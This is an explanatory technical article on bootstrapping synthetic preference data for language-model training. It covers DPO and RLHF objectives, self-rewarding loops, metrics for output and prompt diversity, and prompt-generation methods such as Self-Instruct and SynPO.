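# Bootstrapping Synthetic Preference Data from a Fixed Seed Set, and What It Does to Diversity

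## Preference pairs, seed sets and the training loop

Developers of language models use preference pairs to teach a model which answers people want. A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, the preferred one (called "chosen") and the other (called "rejected"). Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training models from human feedback, gives an example about the capital of France. One answer is just "Paris." The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower, and the annotator picks the longer one. Both answers are correct, and the label records only that one person preferred the longer one. A reader in a hurry might well have picked the shorter one.

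Preference training usually takes many thousands of such pairs, but bootstrapping lets developers start with few. They train a model on a seed set, which is a small collection of prompts, answers or preference pairs, and then use that model to produce and label the data for its own further training. They usually repeat this several times. Bootstrapping can raise benchmark scores at little cost. But because every later example comes from the same small collection and the same model, the data and the model's answers may grow more alike as training goes on.

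The appeal of having a model label preference pairs is mostly that it saves money and time. Judging two answers is easier than writing a good one, but it still takes paid people and detailed written instructions. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 over six weeks, and expects the buyer to throw out a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. Pairs also go out of date, so a team may need to pay annotators repeatedly. Models phrase things differently, and preference training seems to work best on answers sampled from the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert concedes that the evidence for this is thin, but developers act on it. Meta, for example, collected preference data for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages.

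### From comparisons to a training loss

Turning comparisons into training requires some account of how a preference arises. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a numerical score *r*(*x*, *y*), the reward, and makes the probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depend on the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

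Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Equal rewards give each response a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response about a 73 percent chance, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88 percent.

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then train the language model, written π, to produce answers with high reward, subject to a penalty for moving away from a starting point:

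$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model, π_ref, is normally a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much the trained model's output probabilities differ from the reference model's, and the coefficient β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) says the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward estimates are accurate, and preserves variety by stopping the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

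RLHF is heavy to run. With PPO, its standard algorithm, it holds four models in memory at once, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution:

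$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. *Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless, but there is a way around it. Solving the equation for the reward gives

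$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the *Z* terms cancel. With the chosen answer written as *y_w* and the rejected one as *y_l*, and with π_θ for the model under training, what remains is a loss that a developer can minimize directly on the pairs:

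$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)\big], \qquad s_i = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Here *i* stands for *w* or *l*, and *s* is the implicit reward of an answer, a score based on how much more likely the answer is under the trained model than under the reference model. Any model trained with DPO can therefore also score answers, and some bootstrapping methods rely on this.

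When training on the Paris pair begins, the trained model is identical to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the formula gives a 50 percent preference for the long answer. Training then raises the probability of the long answer and lowers that of the short one, with larger updates for pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order. Suppose the long answer becomes twice as likely and the short one half as likely. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are about +0.07 and −0.07, and the preference rises only to 53 percent. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards. Lambert notes in *Lecture 6* of the same course that the chosen answer's probability can therefore fall too, provided the rejected answer's falls faster, in which case the lost probability goes to answers that nobody labelled.

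A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small β lets it move further away. If 73 percent of people prefer the long answer to the short one, the reward difference is 1, and the exact solution multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the long answer rather than the short one by e^(1/β). That factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1, a common setting in bootstrapping work. Training for an epoch or so normally stops well short of this optimum but moves the model toward it, so the model can end up almost always giving an answer that only a moderate majority of the labels favored.

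### The loop and what stays fixed in it

Bootstrapping methods differ in detail but share an outline:

1. Train a starting model on the seed set.
2. Obtain a batch of prompts, either from an existing collection or by generating them.
3. Sample two or more answers to each prompt from the current model.
4. Score the answers and form pairs, with a higher-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected.
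5. Train the model on the new pairs, usually with DPO.
6. Go back to step 2 with the updated model.

One pass through steps 2 to 5 is a round, which papers often call an iteration. Two systems from 2024, which many later ones follow, differ at step 4. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, use the model under training as a judge, meaning a language model that developers prompt to score or compare answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA), instead take the label from the implicit reward. Both systems rely on the expectation that a better model will also label better, giving the next round cleaner data. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) states this expectation explicitly.

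Nearly all such loops keep the human labels fixed, since their purpose is to avoid collecting new ones. The other parts vary, which affects how diverse the data can be. For example, SPA draws new prompts each round from an existing dataset, while Yuan and colleagues generate them from examples in the seed set. A loop like SPA's can therefore include topics missing from its seed set, which is less certain with generated prompts.

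The judge may be frozen or may change with the model. A frozen reward model gives a stable standard, but the answers drift away from the kind of text it was trained on, and its scores become less reliable. Kim and colleagues suggest this is probably why their own labels beat those of an external reward model by a wider margin in the second round than in the first. When the model being trained is also the judge, it changes along with the answers, but its errors enter the training data and can grow in the next round's labels.

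Developers can keep the original reference model throughout or replace it each round with the latest model. SPA uses both, measuring the implicit reward for labelling against the original model and training against the previous round's. The self-rewarding loop in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) also resets the reference every round. Resetting weakens the constraint from β, which then limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. Under the exact solution above, if the reward stayed the same for three rounds, each round would multiply the probabilities by e^(*r*/β) again, and the result would equal a single round with β a third as large. This calculation is only a guide, because real rewards shift between rounds and real training is incomplete.

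### What papers mean by a seed

Strictly, a seed set is fixed if developers add nothing to it from outside, but papers use the term more loosely. SPA starts from about 2,000 labelled pairs and adds no more outside labels, but it adds about 58,000 new prompts over three rounds. Yuan and colleagues come closer to a closed system, though a separate fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes their new prompts. A report that a training loop kept or lost diversity on a fixed seed set is hard to interpret without knowing where the prompts came from.

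Seed sets also differ in what they contain. Some consist of human-labelled preference pairs, and public collections of these exist. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists 17,966 such pairs in the Open Assistant dataset and 118,263 in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

Other seeds consist of pairs that a model labelled, though papers do not always say so clearly. UltraFeedback is the main source of these pairs. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Kim and colleagues describe the seed for their method, SPA, as human-annotated, but they took it from UltraFeedback, so the preferences that SPA spreads are GPT-4's.

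A seed may also contain no preference pairs, only instructions with good answers. Yuan and colleagues used 3,200 of these from Open Assistant, along with 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. A model wrote the judgements, and the researchers kept those whose ranking matched the human one. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach to step-by-step reasoning. With such a seed, the model generates the first rejected answers and is also the first to judge what makes them worse.

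Whether people or models label the preference pairs matters for diversity. The publisher Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter on synthetic data gives a rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many pairs, but a bias present in every label remains, and a model trained on those labels in a loop will keep applying it to new prompts.

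In distillation, a stronger model supplies the answers or labels for training a weaker one, whereas a bootstrapped loop has only its seed set and what the model learned in earlier training. Distillation can therefore pass on judgements that the trained model could not have made. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) takes this approach, using a large model in place of human annotators to reduce cost. In practice the two methods mix. SPA, for example, distils GPT-4 once, through its seed set, and bootstraps from there. The term "self-improvement" can cover both, since Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, apply it to any repeated loop that runs without continuing human annotation, even one that includes a teacher model. Lambert reports that synthetic labels perform comparably to human ones in academic studies, but that the leading laboratories still treat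 their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### The usual benchmarks

Two benchmarks recur in this literature. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's and reports how often a GPT-4 Turbo grader prefers the model's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what that share would be if both answers were equally long. MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, and GPT-4 grades the answers. Both benchmarks score the quality of answers and do not measure diversity.

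The length correction makes the win rate harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose, its plain win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, but its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still shifted one model's corrected rate between 23 and 29 percent through length instructions alone. A gain of a few points after a round of training may therefore reflect a change in length or style. The same gain could occur even if the model's answers have all become more alike, provided the grader scores the common style highly.

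## What diversity means in preference data and how it is measured

Researchers use the word "diversity" for at least five different things, and a round of training can raise one of them while lowering another.

### Five kinds of diversity

Prompt coverage is how much of the range of real requests a dataset's prompts represent. 60,000 prompts about Python cover little of what people ask a general assistant, even if their wording varies widely.

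Response diversity can refer to variety among answers to one prompt or among answers to different prompts. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of low diversity for one prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asked 10,000 times to invent a random person, named more than 10 percent of them Astrid. Kirk and Mediratta scored the two kinds of diversity separately when they compared RLHF with ordinary supervised training, and the two can easily differ. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has no diversity for that prompt, even if its answers to different prompts have nothing in common. If a model instead picks at random from the same five replies for every prompt, it has some diversity for each prompt but no more across all of them.

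The other two kinds concern the labels. One is the mix of preference features, meaning how often each quality, such as conciseness, tone or harmlessness, decides which answer is preferred. The other is the range of people whose preferences the labels represent. If annotators choose the shorter answer in 60 percent of pairs, 60 percent of them may always want brevity while the rest never do, or every annotator may want it 60 percent of the time. The feature mix is the same in both cases, but the dataset contains two groups who disagree only in the first. UltraFeedback, by contrast, has scores for four separate qualities from a single judge, GPT-4.

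A loop like SPA's, which takes in new prompts every round, can cover a wider range of prompts while the model's answers to each prompt become more alike. Readers therefore need to know which kind of diversity the researchers measured to interpret a claim that a method "preserves diversity".

### Counting shared words

The simplest measures count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number:

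$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

If a model answers "a cat sat here" twice and "my dog ran off" twice, the set has 16 words, of which 8 are different, and distinct-1 is 0.5. Longer answers repeat common words more often, so the score tends to fall with length even if the content is just as varied. A corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct-n (EAD), divides instead by the number of different n-grams that random drawing would produce. With *U* different n-grams among *C* in total, and *V* possible ones, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) gives it, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, as

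$$\text{EAD-}n = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right)}$$

Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer using the other answers as references, then averages the scores. A high self-BLEU means low diversity, so many papers report one minus the score. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and combines its share of each text's length into one score. Developers often use it to discard new prompts that are too close to old ones. "The cat sat on the mat" and "on the mat sat the cat" share a series of three words out of six, so their ROUGE-L score is only 0.5 although they mean the same thing.

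All of these measures share that weakness. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), Zhang, Peng and Bollegala compare two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. In the first set, the couple sometimes leaves the dog at home, and in one sentence the dog enjoys the walk. The second set mostly rearranges a single sentence about a daily walk. One minus self-BLEU is 0.49 for the first set and 0.59 for the second, so the paraphrases score as more diverse.

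The same thing happens at a larger scale. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training stages. Between the base model and the final reasoning version, responses to creative writing prompts became more varied in wording, with EAD rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but more similar in meaning, with a measure of semantic difference falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

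Measures of word overlap can also exaggerate a difference in diversity. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human and model answers to the same questions. One minus self-BLEU, on a scale of 100, was 89 for the human answers and 80 for the synthetic ones, but the average difference in meaning was nearly equal, at 0.97 and 0.95. The synthetic answers were about three times as long, which may account for some of their extra overlap.

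### Comparing meanings

To compare meanings, researchers convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The usual diversity score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of answers, also called the mean pairwise distance:

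$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed an alternative that borrows from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. The calculation starts with a table *K* of the similarities between all *n* answers, with ones on the diagonal. Dividing the table by *n* and finding its eigenvalues λ gives numbers that add up to one. Each eigenvalue is roughly the share of the set that one group of similar answers takes up. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

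$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

If the cat and dog answers have nothing in common, their table is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of *K*/4 are ½, ½, 0 and 0. Their entropy is log 2, and the Vendi score is 2, as it should be for two ideas that each appear twice. The measures compare as follows on this set and on two simpler ones:

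| Four answers | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Self-BLEU does not separate the first two rows, because every answer has an exact copy among its references.

Mean pairwise distance has a different problem. It hardly changes once a set is fairly diverse, as Friedman and Dieng point out. With 100 answers spread evenly over 10 unrelated ideas, the distance is 0.91. Doubling the number of ideas to 20 raises it only to 0.96, while the Vendi score doubles from 10 to 20. A loop could therefore lose half its ideas with little change in mean pairwise distance, the more popular measure.

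The Vendi score gives little weight to rare answers. If 90 answers express one idea and 10 express another, the score is 1.38, and losing the second idea would lower it only to 1. A variant with an adjustable setting, the order *q*, can give rare answers more weight, and at *q* = 0.5 the same set scores 1.60. The score also depends on the embedding model, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same one. It measures variety only within a set, so a thousand prompts on every branch of medieval history could score well and still include nothing about programming. Measuring prompt coverage requires comparing the prompts with a sample of real requests.

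The most systematic test of such measures so far is *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), in which Su, Wegmann and colleagues split diversity into three parts. Variety is the number of categories in a dataset, balance is how evenly the items fall into them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. They built series of datasets with 10,000 items each, changed only one part within each series, and checked whether 21 measures ranked the datasets in the right order. No measure responded to one part alone. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score's average rank correlation with the true order was 0.77, and the best measure, an entropy computed on a graph of the embeddings, reached 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did much worse on these sentences than on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

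That advice may be slightly too strong, since the same measure did reasonably well on variety and balance with a different embedding model. The test also used single sentences, so the ranking may not hold for long chatbot answers. Still, much of the evidence on narrowing relies on mean pairwise distance, so small changes in it deserve caution.

### Feature shares and correct answers

For the mix of preference features, researchers can sort pairs by the quality that decided them and compare the shares before and after a round. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which DPO and RLHF use to compare two models' probabilities for answers, works here too. The divergence of the new mix *p* from the old mix *q* is

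$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose conciseness, tone and harmlessness decided 40, 30 and 30 percent of the pairs at first and 70, 20 and 10 percent later. The three terms are 0.392, −0.081 and −0.110, which sum to about 0.20 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

This number measures any change in the mix, including one that increases diversity. Moving from the lopsided mix back to the even one gives 0.23 nats, even though the mix becomes more diverse. The exponential of the entropy, the same calculation as in the Vendi score, measures narrowing better. In the original example, it falls from 2.97 effective features to 2.23. Both measures depend on the list of features, so a quality missing from the list can disappear without affecting either.

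None of these formulas measures the range of people represented, because that requires knowing who gave each label. The nearest substitute is looking at answers on contested topics, but the results are hard to interpret. On PRISM, a dataset of value-laden conversations, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 had lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity in meaning. Yet a classifier that checks whether one text contradicts another still found many contradictions among the reasoning model's answers. The researchers could not tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or was incoherent.

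In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, many papers report pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of *N* sampled answers is correct. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats it as a measure of diversity when *N* is above one. To see why, suppose two models are each right half the time, but one has a 50% chance on every problem while the other always solves the same half. With 16 tries per problem, the first model solves nearly all the problems and the second still solves half.

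Pass@N rewards only variety that leads to a correct answer. As Lanchantin and colleagues note, a model that always gives the same good answer can score well on it. Diversity can also rise without improving pass@N. *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) trained Mistral-7B in a loop on competition mathematics and selected the training pairs for variety. The model's correct solutions were more diverse in meaning than those from an ordinary loop (0.273 versus 0.228), but it solved slightly fewer problems within 50 tries (58.6 versus 60.6 percent).

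Some loss of diversity is welcome because it comes from the model giving fewer wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separate this from the loss of variety among correct answers by measuring diversity among all answers and then among only the correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions, compared with 38 percent on a set of basic programming problems.

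### Checks against human judgement

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) tests whether scores like these match what people mean by diversity. Crowd workers wrote five replies to a prompt with different content, then rephrased one of those replies five times. A good measure should tell the two sets apart. For story endings, the correlation with the true grouping was 0.57 for distinct-n, 0.77 for sentence embeddings and 0.85 for human ratings. For replies in a conversation, all three correlations were lower, at 0.34, 0.59 and 0.63.

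Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 12 measures. They used GPT-4o's ratings as the standard, after finding that these agreed with trained human annotators 80.6 percent of the time. On sentences by GPT-4 Turbo, self-BLEU identified the more diverse of two sets 48 percent of the time, which is about chance. The figure was 64 percent for distinct-4, 77 percent for mean embedding similarity, and 81 percent for the best version of the Vendi score. The gap between the last two is much smaller than Su and colleagues' results would suggest, perhaps because each set held only four sentences.

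In the same study, turning the text into nonsense by randomly shuffling the words of every sentence raised all 12 measures on average. The word-based measures rose most, with distinct-4 going from 93 to nearly 100, while the embedding-based ones barely moved. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) similarly warns that high n-gram diversity can reflect either richness or incoherent randomness. A diversity score is therefore hard to interpret without a quality score.

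People, by contrast, tend to give bad writing lower diversity scores. Tevet and Berant noticed this in pilot tests, and also found that people struggle to rate more than about 10 answers at once. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports what may be the same effect. Human raters gave one method's stories 1.8 out of 5 for quality and only 2.95 for diversity, which was worse relative to the other methods than its automatic scores were. The people interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) had no common definition of diversity in text. They judged it by reading, with some paying attention to tone and others to character names or narrative strategy.

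### Coverage in the theory of preference learning

Theorists use "coverage" in a narrower sense than prompt coverage. It describes how well the answers in a fixed dataset represent the answers that a trained model might give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, assume that the answers in the pairs come from the reference model and define coverage by a bound on a ratio:

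$$\max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

If the reference model gives some answer once in 1,000 tries and the trained model gives it every time, *C* must be at least 1,000. Global coverage means one finite *C* works for every model π that training could produce. Local coverage requires this only for models within a fixed KL divergence of the reference.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of approaching the best model, while online reinforcement learning, which samples from the model during training, needs only local coverage. For example, suppose the reference model gives answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ half the time each and never gives *y*₃. The DPO loss on pairs of *y*₁ and *y*₂ depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A model with probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 therefore has the same loss as one with 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7,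 although the second mostly gives an answer that nobody labelled. In online training, *y*₃ would appear among the second model's own samples and incur the KL penalty.

Real language models give almost every answer some tiny probability, so coverage rarely fails outright. But *C* can be enormous, and the guaranteed limit on the possible shortfall from the best model grows in proportion to *C* times the square root of the average squared error in the learned reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes it as unlikely that a dataset fixed in advance could cover enough for leading models. The problem also appears in experiments. When Song and colleagues added a KL penalty on the model's own samples to DPO, with no new labels, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate at summarizing rose from 44 to 50 percent.

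This kind of coverage has little to do with topics, because the definition takes the prompts as given. A dataset with a single prompt can have better coverage than one with prompts on every subject if its answers span everything a model might say in reply and the other dataset's answers to each prompt are nearly the same.

The distinction matters for bootstrapping because sampling new answers every round can improve coverage in the theorists' sense even as response diversity falls. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that good answers missing from a fixed dataset provide no training signal, whereas a model that generates its own data may come across them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) argues that, with large enough batches, each update brings the model closer to the target and so makes the next batch more informative. But the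 target is the best model according to the reward, which may give a much narrower range of answers than the reference model does.

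## Making new prompts from seed prompts

In a loop where the model writes its own prompts, it trains only on the topics those prompts raise. If it never writes a question about tax law, no later round will contain answers about tax law to label. The method of generating prompts therefore limits topic coverage before any labelling or training begins. Many such methods descend from Self-Instruct (2022), which expands a small handwritten set of tasks into a large one. Newer methods add material from the web, such as keywords, descriptions of people or whole documents.

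### Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, set out to teach GPT-3 to follow instructions with very little human-written data. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and put them in a pool. The procedure then repeats four steps:

1. Draw eight instructions from the pool, six of them handwritten and two that GPT-3 generated earlier. Show them to GPT-3 as examples and have it write new ones.
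2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, with 31 seed instructions as examples.
3. Have GPT-3 write an input and an output for each instruction. For classification tasks it writes the output first, because otherwise most inputs fall into one class. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any.
4. Add an instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. Discard malformed examples and tasks that mention things like images, which GPT-3 could not process.

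Wang and colleagues generated all 52,445 instructions, with 82,439 worked examples, before training GPT-3 on them, so the model stayed the same while the pool grew. Yuan and colleagues generate prompts for their self-rewarding loop in much the same way, but the model that answers them changes every round.

Training raised the model's average ROUGE-L score against the reference answers on 119 unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8. In a sample of 200 generated examples, one of the researchers judged 92 percent of the instructions to be valid tasks but only 58 percent of the outputs to be correct. Wrong outputs matter less in preference training, because the loop can keep the prompts and sample new answers.

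### How the seed shapes later prompts

Each request includes eight example tasks: six handwritten seed tasks and two that GPT-3 wrote after seeing handwritten examples in earlier requests. There are about 37 billion ways to choose six of the 175 seed tasks, so requests hardly ever repeat, but each seed task still appears in about one request in 29.

GPT-3 learned from a huge amount of web text, so it can write about subjects that the 175 seed tasks never mention. Wang and colleagues compared each generated instruction with the most similar seed instruction and found that many had little overlap in wording, though differences in wording are weak evidence about prompt coverage. The seed still makes some topics much more likely than others, because a model that continues a list of examples tends to produce more of the same kind.

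The filter in step 4 cannot correct this, because it only removes prompts. Suppose one in 10,000 of the prompts the model proposes is about tax law, so that 20,000 proposals include about two. If the filter keeps both and discards half of everything else, tax law's share of the data roughly doubles, but there are still only two prompts about it. No threshold lets the filter add a topic that the model never proposes.

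A word-overlap filter also doesn't compare the topics of prompts. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a poem about the tax code" share five words in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L score of 0.77. The filter would reject whichever came second, even though its topic is new. "Compose some verses describing the ocean" shares only "the" with the first request and scores 0.17, so it would pass. The filter can therefore remove the only prompt on one topic while keeping several paraphrases of a prompt on a common topic.

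### A looser filter and changing seeds

*SeDi-Instruct* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) found that the 0.7 threshold is also wasteful, discarding about half of what the model generates. In one run, Self-Instruct had to generate 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, a loss of 58 percent, and the loss grew as the run went on. This is expected, since each new instruction must differ from every earlier one in a growing pool.

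SeDi-Instruct raises the threshold to 0.85, which discards only about 20 percent. To limit the effect of the extra near-duplicates, it spreads them out during training. It converts each instruction into a vector, reduces the vector to four numbers, and sorts the instructions into 16 groups according to which of those numbers are positive. Each training batch of 16 takes one instruction from each group, so every update to the model draws on a mixture of instructions. This balancing changes only which instructions the model sees together, so it cannot add topics that are missing from all the groups.

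SeDi-Instruct starts with the seed tasks from Self-Instruct and renews them using only instructions it has generated. Every ten training steps, it finds the batch with the largest gradient norm, a rough measure of how strongly the batch pushes the model to change. Instructions from that batch that differ enough from the current seeds become new seeds. Each existing seed is scored by the share of instructions generated with its help so far that survived the filter, and the seeds with the lowest scores are removed.

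This rule could narrow the range of topics. The low-scoring seeds that Kim, Kim and Lee list, at about 0.62, include writing a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) and sorting a list of numbers. The high-scoring ones, at about 0.8, include explaining thunder and writing a recommendation letter. Dropping the low-scoring seeds would replace technical tasks with open-ended ones. The scores may also underrate technical tasks, since two requests for regular expressions can be worded almost identically but need quite different answers.

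SeDi-Instruct's reduction in model calls is clearer than its gain in quality. It needed 36 percent fewer calls to GPT-3.5 than Self-Instruct to collect 10,000 instructions. Llama-3-8B, trained on about 30,000 instructions from each method, averaged 46.9 on four benchmarks with SeDi-Instruct and 46.1 with Self-Instruct. These averages differ by less than 2 percent, although the paper describes the difference as 5.2 percent higher accuracy. When the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the instructions instead, the averages fell to about 45.4 and 43.3. The wider gap suggests that the method may help more when the generator is weak, as it usually is in bootstrapping.

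Yang and colleagues place two newer systems in the same family as Self-Instruct. CoT-Self-Instruct (2025) adds step-by-step reasoning to example generation. Autodata (2026) creates, tests and revises its data, while a second loop improves the agent that generates the data.

### SynPO's keyword generator

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, use the seed prompts to train a copy of the starting model to turn keywords into prompts. Their method, SynPO, then generates new prompts without showing the model any example tasks.

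The training data come from 18,000 seed examples, each a prompt with a good answer. For each one, SynPO picks two keywords at random from the prompt and one "noise" keyword from another seed prompt. If the prompt is "How should I prune an old apple tree?", the keywords might be "prune" and "apple", with "invoice" as the noise keyword. The model is given these three words and asked to design a question and its solution, and the training target is the original prompt and answer. Since "invoice" is not in the target, the model learns to leave out words that do not fit and still write a natural request.

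To generate new prompts, SynPO takes the keywords from RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text. The three words in each list come from the same paragraph, so they are usually related. According to a 2024 preprint of the paper, the researchers made a million keyword lists, each from a different paragraph, and dropped the lists that contained personal names or very common words. The generator produces about 50,000 prompts per round.

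The generator learns what a request looks like from the seed, while the web text largely determines what the request is about. A topic missing from all 18,000 seed prompts can therefore still enter the data if someone has written about it online. This is the main advantage over Self-Instruct, but it depends on input from outside the seed. The seed's prompts come from UltraFeedback and its answers from GPT-4 Turbo, so SynPO also distils a stronger model before the loop begins.

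Dong and colleagues compared 1,000 SynPO prompts with samples from UltraFeedback, Self-Instruct and UltraChat, a set of model-written conversations. The SynPO prompts had the lowest average embedding similarity to one another. However, Su and colleagues advise against using this kind of average. Keywords from random web pages would also spread the prompts out even if nobody would ask such questions.

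A more practical test is whether the prompts train a better model. The researchers took 20,000 prompts from each source and ran one round with Llama3-8B. They did this with SynPO's own way of making pairs and also with a simpler one, in which the model samples five answers and a scoring model picks the best and the worst. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent:

| Source of prompts | SynPO pairs, length-controlled | SynPO pairs, plain | Best and worst of five, length-controlled |
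|---|---|---|---|
| SynPO | 24.3 | 24.5 | 9.2 |
| Manually collected (UltraFeedback) | 23.8 | 25.6 | 7.8 |
| Self-Instruct | 21.7 | 21.4 | 9.1 |
| SynPO and manually collected, mixed | 23.4 | 29.4 | 14.2 |

SynPO's lead over the manually collected prompts, 24.3 to 23.8, is too small to mean much, and the manually collected prompts have the higher plain win rate. Its lead over Self-Instruct is larger but almost disappears with the simpler pairs. The Self-Instruct prompts also seem to be the published ones, which GPT-3 wrote, so the two sets differ in generator as well as method. The results do support the claim that a 2024 model of 8 billion parameters can write prompts about as useful for training as those in a well-known public collection. Mixing the two gives the best results in two of the three columns, perhaps because each covers topics that the other misses.

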